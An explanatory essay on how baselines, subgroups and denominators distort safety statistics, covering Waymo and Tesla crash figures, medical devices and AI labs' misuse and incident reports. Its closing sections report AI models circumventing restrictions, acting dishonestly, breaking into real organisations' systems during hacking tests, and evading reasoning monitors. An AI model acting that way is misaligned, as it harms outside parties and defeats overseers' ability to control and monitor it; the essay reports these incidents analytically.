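If a factor meets both conditions, standardising for it gives the product's effect. Stone size meets the first condition because the operation could not change the stone's original size. *Causal Confirmation Measures* classifies it as a confounder because it affected both the choice of operation and the result. But if patients also differed in age or general health, stone size alone might not meet the second condition, and then neither the total nor the subgroup results would be correct.

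SAT scores show how subgroups can mislead. Between 1992 and 2002, the average verbal score on this US college admission test rose from 501 to 516. Yet the average fell among students at every grade level, from A+ down to C, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Schools had started grading more generously, and the share of students with an A− or better rose from 31% to 41%. Students who would once have been the best in the B groups were now in the A groups, which lowered the average in both.

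Safety data could mislead in the same way. Suppose cars start braking earlier, which turns some severe crashes into moderate ones. The severe group loses its mildest crashes, and the moderate group gains crashes worse than its usual ones. Injuries per crash could then rise in both groups even though fewer people were hurt overall.

### Empty robotaxis

Robotaxis change vehicle occupancy, because only a driverless car can travel empty. Carrying fewer people is one way they reduce injuries, so by Pearl's rule, a city that wants to know how many people robotaxis injure per mile should not adjust for occupancy. A passenger, however, needs the effect for occupied cars alone.

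Answering the passenger's question requires splitting both crashes and miles by occupancy, because a crash rate divides one by the other. Teoh and colleagues note that neither Waymo's mileage nor human drivers' mileage is available separately for trips with and without a passenger.

The answer to the city's question also depends on the traffic that empty trips add. Suppose a fleet has 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, and 40% of its miles are empty. It drives 1.67 miles for each mile with a passenger. If every passenger would otherwise have driven a private car directly to the destination, injury crashes per passenger mile fall by 1 − 0.18 × 1.67, or 70%.

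### Roads chosen by the driver or the car

Road type is usually a confounder in comparisons of driver assistance, as it was for Autopilot. The hypothetical system above should therefore be judged separately on each road type, and it fails that comparison.

The conclusion could change if the system affected where people drove. Pearl proves that if an action makes an event more likely in every subgroup and doesn't change the mix of subgroups, it must make the event more likely in the whole population. The system might change that mix if, for example, a driver who buys it starts taking the highway to work because the car can steer itself there.

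In the invented example, the owners had 182 crashes in 200 million miles. If they had driven the same roads manually, they would have had 168. But at the manual rates, each million miles moved from city streets to highways prevents 1.1 crashes. If the system had led owners to move more than about 13 million miles onto highways, it would have reduced the total number of crashes despite being worse on both kinds of road. To find out whether it did, the company would need records of where the same people drove before they had the system.

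The roads a robotaxi uses depend on where passengers ask to go and which route the company chooses. Waymo says its mix of driving "largely reflects user demand". Passengers' destinations are a confounder, because a downtown trip would be riskier than a suburban one with any driver. But any risk that the choice of route adds or avoids is attributable to the product.

Matching the human baseline to the streets the cars used removes both parts. This could hide the added risk when the cars had to avoid freeways. In Phoenix, Waymo's rate on surface streets is 0.56 injury crashes per million miles, 71% below the human rate on similar streets. But some passengers would otherwise have taken the freeway, where the human rate is about 0.7. If the two figures count injuries in the same way, the reduction for those trips is only about 20%, and it could be smaller still if the surface route is longer.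 Comparing trips with the same start and destination would account for this.

### Hunting for a subgroup

Someone who dislikes a total can keep splitting the data until they get a result they prefer. Pearl warns that additional factors can reverse any statistical relationship. In one of his examples, students who smoke get higher grades than students who don't. Within each age group, smokers get lower grades, and after a further split by parents' income, they get higher grades again. An analyst can't tell when to stop splitting the data without knowing what causes what.

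Small subgroups make the search easier because chance has more influence on them. Among the ten main crash types in the comparison by Teoh and colleagues, Waymo had a higher rate than human drivers only for crashes involving cyclists. A critic could report "19% more cyclist crashes" from three crashes, when 2.5 would be expected at the human rate. Even if Waymo's true reduction in cyclist crashes were 68%, the same as its overall reduction, it would have three or more such crashes about one time in 20. With ten crash types to choose from, one result that unusual isn't surprising.

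An admirer of Waymo could do the same with rollovers. Waymo had no single-vehicle rollovers, but at the human rate it would have had only 0.55 on average over the same distance. A fleet with the human rate would have a 58% chance of having none.

Later figures suggest that the bad results were mostly noise. By June 2026, Waymo had 9 injury crashes involving cyclists, compared with 65 expected at the human rate. In Austin, where two crashes had put it 3% above human drivers, its injury crash rate was 84% lower than theirs over 21 million miles. These comparisons count only injury crashes and use Waymo's own baseline, so they don't repeat the earlier test exactly.

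Leaving a subgroup out of the total can have the same effect as picking one to highlight. In one update, Waymo (2025) excluded Atlanta and Mountain View from its combined result because it had driven too few miles there. Including the two cities would probably have slightly improved its injury results, because its cars had no reported crashes in Atlanta and two in Mountain View, neither of which injured anyone.

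A company can make its choice of subgroups easier to trust by naming them before it sees the results, explaining why it expects each one to affect risk, and publishing the counts for all of them. Outsiders who reanalyze the data should do the same, since they can just as easily pick subgroups that suit their argument.

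## Baselines that shift or do not match

Some baselines cover vehicles or events too different from the product's to support a comparison. A company may also redefine a reasonable baseline between reports, so that figures from before and after the change are not directly comparable. When the baseline is the product's own past record, other things may have changed too. All of these problems appear in published figures for Tesla's driver assistance.

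### Tesla's American average

In November 2025 Tesla published a safety report on Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025), cars using FSD in North America had 715 major collisions in more than 3.6 billion miles, or one every 5.11 million miles. Tesla's figure for the average American vehicle was one every 698,781 miles. Tesla advertised this 7.3-fold difference as "7x fewer major collisions".

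Tesla calculates that American average, which no government agency publishes. The company divides the miles travelled by all vehicles in the United States by the estimated number of vehicles in tow-away crashes. The crash estimate comes from a federal sample of police-reported crashes after which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla chose this sample because it considers those crashes closest in severity to its own "major collisions", in which an airbag or another single-use restraint deploys.

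The match is poor because many cars need a tow even when no airbag went off, and the federal count includes every vehicle in the crash, even those that were driven away. Reuters (2026) asked Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician at the University of Michigan, to redo an earlier version of the comparison, in which Tesla claimed ten times the average distance between crashes. The federal data also record airbag deployments, so Benedetti used airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell from ten times to about three.

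If the same correction applies to the 2025 report, 7.3 becomes roughly 2.4. That correction may be too large, because Tesla also counts crashes that triggered restraints other than airbags. Two other mismatches also work against Tesla by making the average American driver look safer. The federal mileage includes trucks and motorcycles, but their crashes count only if a passenger vehicle needed towing, and the police never hear about some crashes. These mismatches seem unlikely to offset a threefold error.

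Koopman, an engineering professor at Carnegie Mellon University, objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old and lacks safety equipment that new cars of every make have. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, according to figures cited by Reuters. A comparison with old cars can't show whether a new Tesla is safer than another new car, or whether switching on FSD affects safety.

Tesla also reports separate averages for highways and other roads, but the federal sources have no breakdown that matches its data. It therefore borrows the proportions from its own customers' manual driving:

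- US highway rate = US overall rate × (manual Tesla highway rate ÷ manual Tesla overall rate)

This gives one major collision every 1.5 million miles on highways and one every 505,000 miles elsewhere. The threefold difference comes from data on Tesla drivers and may not hold for Americans in general. If the true difference were twofold, the same overall average would imply one collision about every 1.1 million miles on highways and every 550,000 miles elsewhere. FSD's advantage would then be larger on highways than Tesla reports, and slightly smaller on other roads. An error in the split therefore shifts the advantage from one type of road to the other without inflating the total.

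Koopman found a more telling inconsistency in the report. Tesla considers its own pre-2014 cars, which have no active safety features, reasonably comparable to the average American car because they are about as old. Yet off the highway these cars travelled 776,000 miles per major collision, 54% further than the report's figure for the average American car. Their drivers may be more careful or use safer roads, or Tesla may be missing crashes. The gap could also come from comparing airbag crashes with tow-aways.

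### Comparing Teslas with other Teslas

On highways, cars using FSD travelled 8.9 million miles per major collision, 5.9 times Tesla's figure for the American average. Koopman points out that manually driven Teslas with active safety features travelled about 5 million. FSD's figure is 1.8 times that, which means 44% fewer major collisions per mile, compared with 83% fewer when the baseline is the American average.

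Tesla replies that the comparison within its own fleet is the "most direct and statistically valid" one and that the American average merely reinforces it. The first claim is right, because the same sensors record both groups and a major collision means the same thing in each. Tesla's application for European approval includes fuller figures for North America from January to October 2025.

| Type of road | FSD: major collisions / million miles | FSD rate | Manual rate, with active safety | Difference |
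|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 142 / 1,206 | 0.118 | 0.213 | 45% lower |
| Arterial (main through roads) | 29 / 201 | 0.144 | 0.459 | 69% lower |
| Urban collector | 162 / 423 | 0.383 | 0.760 | 50% lower |
| Local access | 49 / 82 | 0.597 | 0.999 | 40% lower |
| All roads | 382 / 1,912 | 0.200 | 0.507 | 61% lower |

The bottom row is a new calculation from Tesla's counts. It overstates FSD's advantage because 63% of FSD miles were on highways, compared with 46% of manual miles. At the manual rates for each type of road, the FSD miles would have produced about 752 major collisions. The actual count was 382, which is 49% lower, with an interval from roughly 44% to 54%. FSD's advantage is therefore much smaller than the advertised sevenfold difference, but it remains after adjusting for road type.

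In the European application, Tesla says these figures don't control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the driving, such as turns across traffic. It describes the results as observational associations, not causal estimates. But on its public safety page, Tesla calls the improvement "clear and undeniable".

Vehicle age may still affect the comparison, because the FSD group includes only cars with Hardware 4, a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer, while Tesla sets no such limit for the manual group. Koopman adds that people who pay for FSD may be older or more careful, or may live near better roads. Tesla's five-second rule for attributing crashes may also assign some FSD crashes to manual driving.

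These differences could explain the whole 49% only if they made manual miles about twice as risky as FSD miles on the same type of road. Any one of them is unlikely to do that, but together they could account for a good part of the 49%. The figures are reasonable evidence that Teslas have fewer serious crashes per mile while FSD is on. It is unknown how much of the difference comes from the software and how much from who uses it and when.

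### Averages that move between reports

The tenfold claim that Benedetti checked covered both FSD and the simpler Autopilot. In November 2025 Tesla removed Autopilot from the calculation, and the claim dropped to sevenfold. This improved the calculation, since Autopilot's easy highway miles had inflated the total, but it also means that the drop from ten to seven is not evidence of a decline in safety.

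The American average has also changed. Tesla's first report, for the third quarter of 2018, used an average of 481,000 miles per crash, according to InsideEVs. Autopilot users travelled 3.35 million miles per crash that quarter, or 7.0 times as far. The same record would be only 4.8 times the average that Tesla used in November 2025. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026) reports that the average had fallen to about 660,000 miles by February 2026. That drop alone would raise the FSD multiple from 7.3 to 7.7.

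Motorhead (2026), in a critical newsletter article titled *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, reports that Tesla was claiming nine times fewer major collisions by November 2026. Motorhead argues that FSD's record is getting worse, and notes that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. At the rates in the table above, that shift would raise the overall crash rate by about 7% even if FSD drove as well as before, so a fixed baseline would be unfair to Tesla.

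Tesla at first published separate crash rates for driving with Autopilot, driving without it but with active safety features, and driving with neither. For quarters from the spring of 2021 onward, it reported only two categories, with and without Autopilot. Between 5 and 8 January 2023, it replaced the figures for all earlier quarters with figures in the same two categories. Goodall (2023), in *A Note on Tesla's Revised Safety Report Crash Rates*, recovered the old figures from the Internet Archive and earlier research.

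Tesla explained that it had found duplicate reports, invalid mileage records and events in which no restraint had deployed. The corrections lowered Autopilot's crash rate by an average of only 3.6% but changed the baseline far more. This table shows Goodall's figures in crashes per 100 million miles.

| Period and version | Autopilot | Baseline | Autopilot's apparent advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
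| First quarter of 2021, original | 23.9 | 48.8 (manual, with active safety) | 51% |
| First quarter of 2021, revised | 21.6 | 101.6 (all without Autopilot) | 79% |
| Eleven-quarter average, original | 27.6 | 48.7 (manual, with active safety) | 43% |
| Eleven-quarter average, revised | 27.0 | 71.3 (all without Autopilot) | 62% |

A combined category should lie between the two groups that it replaces, and closer to the larger one. In the second quarter of 2020, the original rates were 44.1 with active safety features and 64.1 without them, and the revised rate was 61.3. The share of driving without active safety features would then have to be:

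- (61.3 − 44.1) ÷ (64.1 − 44.1) = 0.86

That is hard to believe, because Teslas switch on automatic emergency braking at the start of every drive, and a survey of other makes that Goodall cites found 93% of comparable systems switched on. In seven of the eleven quarters, the revised rate is also higher than both original rates, which is impossible for a weighted average of the two, so Tesla must have reclassified or removed some crashes or miles. Goodall considered several explanations, including unusual definitions of "active safety" and missing data, but could not tell from published figures which was right.

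Tesla's newer figures raise the same doubt. In its old format, the company reported one crash every 993,000 miles without Autopilot for the third quarter of 2025, according to Collision Repair Mag's *Self Assessment*. The counts in the European application imply one major collision every 1.96 million miles of manual driving from January to October 2025. Cars without active safety features made up 0.6% of those miles. The two series may use different definitions of a crash or cover different territory. If they don't, the old format roughly doubled the baseline crash rate, and Autopilot's advantage that quarter was about 3.2 times instead of 6.4.

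Changes in government reporting rules can also make figures from different years hard to compare. In June 2025, federal rules stopped requiring companies to report some minor crashes. A robotaxi fleet's reported crash rate could therefore fall between 2024 and 2026 even if its driving did not change. Counting only crashes that companies had to report throughout the period, such as those with an airbag deployment, would give a better measure of the trend.

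Waymo also revises its baselines, sometimes in its own favour, but readers can use its release notes and old data files to judge changes such as matching human crashes to the streets its cars use. By contrast, Tesla's original Autopilot figures are no longer on its website.

### The 40% attributed to Autosteer

Comparing a product with its own past removes the need to find a similar fleet, but the comparison is valid only if nothing else changes. In 2016 the federal regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation after a Tesla in Autopilot mode hit a truck crossing a Florida highway, killing the Tesla's driver. NHTSA closed the case in January 2017. In its report, it compared crash rates before and after the installation of Autosteer, the part of Autopilot that steers the car.

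Electrek reported that the agency used data supplied by Tesla and found that airbag crashes fell from 1.3 to 0.8 per million miles. The agency described this as a drop of almost 40%. Fortune (2017) reported that Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, promoted the finding on Twitter the same day.

Quality Control Systems, a small data analysis firm in Maryland, asked for the underlying data. NHTSA refused, and the firm obtained the data only after two years and a threat of court proceedings, according to Autocar. The firm published its results in *NHTSA’s Implausible Safety Claim for Tesla’s Autosteer Driver Assistance System* (2019).

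The firm found that many records lacked the car's mileage at the moment of installation. Without that number, nobody can say how many miles the car had covered before Autosteer and how many after. NHTSA had left out the miles it couldn't classify. If crashes stay in the count while miles drop out, the crash rate comes out too high. For instance, suppose the true rate was 0.8 throughout, but 38% of the earlier miles were missing:

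- Apparent rate before Autosteer: 0.8 ÷ 0.62 = 1.3
- Apparent reduction: 1 − 0.8 ÷ 1.3 = 38%

Missing mileage could therefore produce the whole effect. Safety Research & Strategies' *New Analysis Challenges Bold Tesla Claims* reports that the airbag crash rate rose by 59% after installation among cars with exact mileage for both periods. Tesla objected that this calculation used only 5,714 of the 43,781 cars in the data.

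Tesla's objection has some merit. So few cars would have had perhaps a few dozen airbag crashes, so chance could have strongly affected the result, and cars with complete records may not be typical. The 59% figure isn't good evidence that Autosteer was dangerous. But the objection doesn't make the 40% figure reliable, because the mileage for the additional cars is still missing.

Complete records would not have fixed the comparison's other weaknesses. Some cars already had Autosteer when Tesla sold them, so they contributed miles only to the "after" side. Tesla had added automatic emergency braking to its cars in March 2015, about seven months before Autosteer, so some of the "before" miles came from cars without emergency braking.

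The size of the claimed effect should also have raised suspicion. NHTSA counted all driving after installation, including miles with Autosteer off. Even a system that prevented every crash while it was on could cut total crashes by 38% only if at least 38% of them would otherwise have happened while it was on. No system prevents every crash, and drivers used Autopilot mostly on freeways, where crashes are relatively rare.

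NHTSA retreated from the finding before the firm published its report. In May 2018 the agency told Reuters that it had made only a "cursory comparison" to see whether Autosteer might have increased crashes, and had not assessed how well the technology worked. Checking for an increase in crashes was sensible in a defect investigation, but by then Tesla had been citing the 40% figure as evidence of a benefit for more than a year.

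A before-and-after comparison is more convincing when it includes an untreated group, as the one in Tesla's European application does. On urban collector roads, FSD's rate of major collisions fell by 43% between 2024 and 2025, while the rate for manually driven Teslas with active safety features fell by 2%. Changes in weather or traffic that affected all Teslas can't explain the difference, but a change in who used FSD could, because FSD mileage on those roads grew more than fivefold. On highways, FSD's rate rose by 17%, which is well within what chance could produce.

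### Black spots that improve by themselves

Before-and-after comparisons are especially misleading when someone acts because the "before" figure was unusually bad. In road safety, for example, a council may rebuild the junctions that had the most crashes one year and find fewer crashes there the next. Some of those junctions were dangerous, but others had only been unlucky and would probably have had fewer crashes the next year anyway, an effect called *regression to the mean*.

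In an invented town with 1,000 junctions, 800 have a true average of 1 crash a year and 200 have an average of 4. The council picks every junction that had at least five crashes this year. If crashes follow the Poisson distribution, it will pick about 77 junctions with 468 crashes between them. Next year, the same junctions will have about 300 crashes even if the council does nothing, a fall of 36%. The council chose the right places, since nearly all the selected junctions belong to the dangerous group, but it would still get credit for an improvement it didn't cause.

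Engineers can correct for this by blending each junction's own count with the average for similar junctions, a method called empirical Bayes:

- Expected crashes = *w* × average for all junctions + (1 − *w*) × the junction's own count
- *w* = *m* ÷ (*m* + *v*)

Here *m* is the average number of crashes per junction and *v* is the variance of the junctions' true rates. In the example, *m* is 1.6 and *v* is 1.44, so *w* is 0.53. The selected junctions averaged 6.1 crashes, and the formula predicts 3.7 for the following year, close to the true 3.9. The council should compare its results with that prediction rather than 6.1.

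This problem arose with Britain's speed cameras, which officials usually placed where serious crashes had recently happened. *The National Safety Camera Programme: Four-year evaluation report* (Gains and colleagues, 2005) examined a sample of urban sites and attributed more of the fall in fatal and serious collisions to regression to the mean than to the cameras. The cameras still appeared to help, but their effect was much smaller than the raw fall in collisions.

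The same illusion can make a software update look effective. Tesla's driverless robotaxis had about 3 crashes a month from May to July 2026, 9 in August and 6 in September, according to Motorhead. If Tesla had released an update at the end of August, it could have reported a one-third drop in crashes. But if 15 crashes are spread at random over two equally risky months, the split will be at least as uneven as 9 and 6 about 60% of the time.

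Regression to the mean matters most when a company fixes whatever went wrong last month and then measures the same thing again. It doesn't explain the Autosteer result, because Tesla installed Autosteer across its fleet rather than choosing cars that had just crashed.

### Medical devices and their predecessors

Medical researchers sometimes compare patients who receive a new device with patients from an earlier study, called *historical controls*. This is cheaper than a randomised trial and sometimes the only practical option, but ordinary care may have improved since the earlier study.

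In 2005, for example, American regulators approved the Wingspan stent, a mesh tube that holds open narrowed arteries in the brain, for limited use based on a small study without a control group. *Stenting versus Aggressive Medical Therapy for Intracranial Arterial Stenosis* (Chimowitz, Lynn and colleagues, 2011) later reported on 451 patients randomly assigned to intensive drug treatment with or without the stent. Within a year, 20.0% of the stent group had a stroke or early death, compared with 12.2% of the group without it.

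Similar patients in an earlier trial had a risk of about 25%. A comparison with those patients would have made the stent appear to cut the risk by a fifth. But the risk was 64% higher with the stent than among patients treated at the same time without it, because better drug treatment had roughly halved the baseline since the earlier trial.

Regulation can also let the baseline shift. In the United States, most moderate-risk medical devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. That older device may have entered the market the same way. If each generation has a failure rate 5% higher than the last, a study of ordinary size will probably miss the difference. After ten such increases, the failure rate is 63% higher than the original (1.05¹⁰ = 1.63), even though each comparison looked acceptable.

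*The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip* (Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg, 2013) traced DePuy's ASR XL artificial hip through 95 earlier devices over more than five decades. Surgeons had abandoned some of those devices because too many failed. DePuy recalled the hip in 2010, after British data showed that about 13% of patients needed another operation within five years. Similarity to a device on the market was a poor baseline when nobody checked how well that device had worked.

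Software makes the drift faster, because a company or hospital can change a product overnight while the accuracy figure in the brochure stays the same. The change may also be to something other than the AI. *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance in Breast Cancer Screening* (de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues, 2023) tested a commercial cancer-detection program on three years of images from a Scottish screening service, which had upgraded the software on its X-ray machines partway through that period. The program flagged about three times as many women for further tests after the upgrade, and the researchers had to set a separate threshold for each version of the machines' software. The cancer-detection program did not change, so checking its version number would not have revealed the problem.

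## Misuse rates and incident counts published by AI labs

AI labs, which develop general-purpose models such as ChatGPT and Claude, have a problem similar to the Scottish screening service's because they rely on automatic detection to report how people use their products. Their staff can't read hundreds of millions of conversations, so the labs use a *classifier*, a system that labels conversations or outputs, and publish figures based on what it flags.

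AI labs publish estimates of how common a certain kind of conversation is, counts of banned accounts, descriptions of individual misuse campaigns, and disclosures of incidents in which a model itself did something harmful. Many of these reports include no measure of exposure.

### Users or messages?

In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT users in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and put the figure for messages at 0.05%. The company gave no user total with these estimates, but ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time. "Over a million people a week" and "one message in 2,000" both fairly describe these data but leave very different impressions.

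OpenAI published similar pairs of figures for two other concerns. The last two columns are calculated from its percentages.

| Signs of | Weekly users | Messages | User share ÷ message share | People per week, at 800 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 7 | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% | 3 | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 5 | 1.2 million |

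In the middle row, OpenAI's user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while its message figure also covers implicit signs and suicidal thoughts. With the narrower definition, the message share would presumably be lower and the gap wider than threefold. The psychosis row uses one definition throughout, so its gap comes only from counting users instead of messages. Because the figures are rounded, that gap could be anywhere from about fourfold to fifteenfold. One person can show several of these signs, so adding up the rows would count some people more than once.

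The user share is higher because a person counts after a single worrying message, however many ordinary ones they send. If everyone began sending twice as many messages about recipes and homework, the message share would halve even if the same number of people were in distress.

The share of users depends on the length of the period. If the same people show signs of suicidal intent every week, the yearly figure is 0.15%, the same as the weekly one. If they are different people each week and the user base stays the same, the yearly figure is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%. We can't tell from the weekly figure alone which is closer to the truth. Planning crisis services requires the number of people, but measuring how often the model faces a conversation it could mishandle requires the number of messages or conversations.

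The unit matters even more when a model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a digest of the system card (safety document) that Anthropic published with Claude Mythos Preview, gives monitoring results as shares of completions, where a completion is a single model output. Fewer than 0.01% of completions involved getting around a restriction, and fewer than 0.0002% involved clearly dishonest behaviour.

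Customers who give an agent whole tasks need the rate per task. The rate per completion makes the risk look much smaller, because an agent can produce hundreds of completions in one task. If a task takes 200 completions, and each independently has a 0.01% chance of circumventing a restriction, about 2% of tasks will include a circumvention. The real share is probably lower, because 0.01% is an upper limit and such events are likely to cluster in a few difficult tasks.

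### The classifier's share of the result

A misuse rate is usually the share of messages or users that a classifier flags, which includes some harmless cases and leaves out some real ones. As with the retinopathy software, sensitivity is the share of true cases caught and specificity the share of harmless cases left alone:

- Flagged share = prevalence × sensitivity + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)

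Suppose 0.1% of messages are truly misuse, and the classifier has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%. The lab then improves the specificity to 99.95%:

- Before: 0.1% × 80% + 99.9% × 0.1% = 0.18%
- After: 0.1% × 80% + 99.9% × 0.05% = 0.13%

The lab could report a 28% reduction in misuse even though people misused the model as often as before. The reduction comes entirely from removing some of the false alarms, which made up more than half of the original flags.

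OpenAI acknowledges this difficulty in a footnote. It has to accept some false alarms to catch a useful share of the true cases. Similarly, even a very accurate test for a disease that affects one person in 10,000 may flag more healthy people than sick ones. However, OpenAI doesn't give its classifier's sensitivity or specificity, or say whether it corrected its estimates for false alarms. If its 0.01% for signs of psychosis or mania is the share of messages flagged, a classifier with a specificity of 99.99% could have produced the whole figure from false alarms alone. OpenAI may well have checked for this, but outsiders can't do so without knowing the classifier's error rates.

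A lab that knows its classifier's error rates can correct for them by rearranging the formula:

- Prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this recovers the true 0.1%. But the correction requires a very precise estimate of specificity. If the lab still assumes 99.9% after specificity improves to 99.95%, it will calculate a prevalence of 0.037%, little more than a third of the true rate. Distinguishing between these two specificities requires checking many harmless messages. In 10,000 such messages, the old classifier would raise about 10 false alarms and the new one about 5, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In 100,000, the expected numbers are 100 and 50, a difference much harder to attribute to chance.

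Sensitivity can also change, especially when people try to avoid detection, for example by rephrasing a request or dividing it among several accounts so that each part looks innocent. If misuse doubled to 0.2% while sensitivity fell from 80% to 40%, the original classifier would still flag 0.18% of messages, and the lab would report no change.

Labs also don't store all of their traffic. For example, some business customers have agreements that prevent the lab from storing their conversations. The lab can still screen these conversations as they happen, but it can't recheck them later with a better classifier. Suppose a lab calculates its misuse rate from the 80% of traffic that it stores and finds 0.1%. If the rate in the other 20% is 0.5%, the overall rate is 0.18%, nearly double the published figure. The published rate could also be too high, since large companies that negotiate such terms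 may misuse the model less than anonymous users do.

OpenAI's estimates may contain none of these errors, but the missing error rates and the different definitions for users and messages are documented.

### When the app grows faster

A lab's overall misuse rate can also fall because its mix of users changes. In a hypothetical example, people use a model either through a consumer app or through a developer interface, which lets programmers build the model into their own software. Misuse becomes more common in both, but the app grows ninefold. The overall rate can still fall if misuse is less common in the app than in the developer interface.

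| | Messages before (millions) | Misuse rate before | Messages after (millions) | Misuse rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App | 50 | 0.10% | 450 | 0.12% |
| Developer interface | 50 | 1.0% | 50 | 1.2% |
| Total | 100 | 0.55% | 500 | 0.23% |

The total misuse rate falls by nearly 60% because the app's share of traffic grows from 50% to 90%, which is another case of Simpson's paradox. With the original traffic mix, the new rate would be 0.5 × 0.12% + 0.5 × 1.2% = 0.66%, a rise of 20%. The number of misuse messages more than doubles, from 550,000 to 1.14 million.

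All three results are correct. The 20% rise is the best guide to whether users of each service have become more likely to misuse it. The number of messages matters more to people targeted by scams or cyberattacks, because harmless conversations elsewhere make no difference to them. The falling total mainly reflects the app's success.

OpenAI's prevalence estimates cover ChatGPT as a whole, without a breakdown by country, age or subscription type. A later estimate could therefore differ because ChatGPT had attracted different users. OpenAI lists changes in user behaviour among the reasons its figures may change.

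### Eleven million banned accounts

Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) shows that the company banned 11.4 million accounts in the first half of 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months.

| Period | Banned accounts |
|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million |

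Anthropic doesn't publish the number of users, accounts or conversations alongside these totals. If the number of accounts also grew eightfold, the share that Anthropic banned didn't change, but if it only doubled, the share quadrupled. Even a known ban rate would be hard to interpret, because it would depend on both how many people broke the rules and how many of them the company caught.

The stated grounds for a ban have changed too. The August 2025 edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* mentions only violations of the usage policy, which lists what people may not do with Claude. By January 2026 Anthropic had added violations of its terms of service and of its rules on which regions it serves. Someone who used Claude only to write poems, but from an unsupported country, would count under the new wording but not the old. It is unclear how much this affected the totals, because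 Anthropic may already have been banning such accounts without mentioning them.

The number of accounts also differs from the number of people, because one operator can use software to open thousands of accounts, and a banned user can open another and lose that one too. A large wave of automatically created accounts, better detection, or a real increase in misuse could each explain much of the jump in 2026, and the published totals don't distinguish between them.

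Appeals provide some evidence about mistaken bans. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and overturned 42,000 bans, or 10.6% of the number appealed. In the second half of 2024, according to Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025), it received 36,000 appeals and overturned 1,500 bans, or 4.2%. The company may have been making more mistakes by 2026, or reviewing appeals more generously. (Some appeals may also concern bans from an earlier period.)

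The overturned bans are only 0.37% of all bans in the first half of 2026, but most people who lost an account never appealed. If 10.6% of all bans were mistaken, there would be about 1.2 million mistaken bans. That estimate is probably far too high, since people with a good case have more reason to appeal. Anthropic could narrow the range by reviewing a random sample of all bans, including uncontested ones.

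Reports of child sexual abuse material are somewhat easier to interpret. In the same six months, Anthropic sent 15,079 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for them. Of these, 12,614, or 84%, came from matching an uploaded file to a known image by its digital fingerprint. This method raises few false alarms, but it can't find new material. Another 2,018 reports came from a classifier that looks for images nobody has catalogued. When a company introduces such a classifier, its total goes up even if people keep uploading the same files.

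User reports are another source of cases. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes a system that combines the company's own detection with user reports for the services the European law covers. A more visible reporting button could therefore raise the number of cases.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish threat reports, which describe particular attackers and how they used a model. A detailed case can prove that a certain kind of misuse happens and may help other companies recognise it. But the lab chooses which cases to investigate and publish, so a fall from ten cases in one report to five in the next is no evidence that misuse has declined.

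### Three incidents, then four

Anthropic's 2026 search for security incidents shows how the number of incidents found depends on the search. PBS reports that Anthropic began a large review of its own tests in response to OpenAI's disclosure that its models had hacked another company. *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the company examined 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet and found three incidents across six runs. The instructions for these hacking exercises said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had left the connection open, and Claude broke into real organisations' systems.

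Anthropic's disclosure gives both the number of affected runs and the total number of runs, which most incident reports do not. The rate is 4.3 affected runs per 100,000. Counting incidents instead of runs halves the rate to 2.1, because four of the runs attacked the same target and Anthropic treated them as one incident.

In a follow-up assessment, Anthropic said its search had missed a set of transcripts (records of what the model did in a run) from tests that also had internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January 2026. The company then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

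The rates below are calculated from Anthropic's counts. The company doesn't publish them in this form.

| Exposure | Affected runs | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 141,006 runs that could have had internet access | 6 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access | 7 | 1 in 1.3 million |
| 481 million transcripts of all kinds | 7 | 1 in 69 million |

The choice of exposure changes the rate almost 3,000-fold, although the last two rows add only one affected run. The first row is the most informative because a model can't break into an outside system if it has no connection to one. In most of the 481 million transcripts, the model probably never had the opportunity, so the total is a poor denominator for a rate, though it is good evidence of how widely Anthropic looked.

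The wider search found all four known incidents, but it may still have missed others. Four out of four is consistent with a sensitivity as low as 47%, by the same reasoning as the rule of three (0.47⁴ is about 0.05). The known incidents may also have been the easiest to find. Anthropic reports that separate monitors, which read Claude's written reasoning, would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because that reasoning led them to classify the target as simulated.

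Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes hacking tests that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran on Claude Mythos 5. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test that affected real people and organisations. This rate of 21%, with an interval from roughly 11% to 35%, is about 4,900 times the rate in Anthropic's July review.

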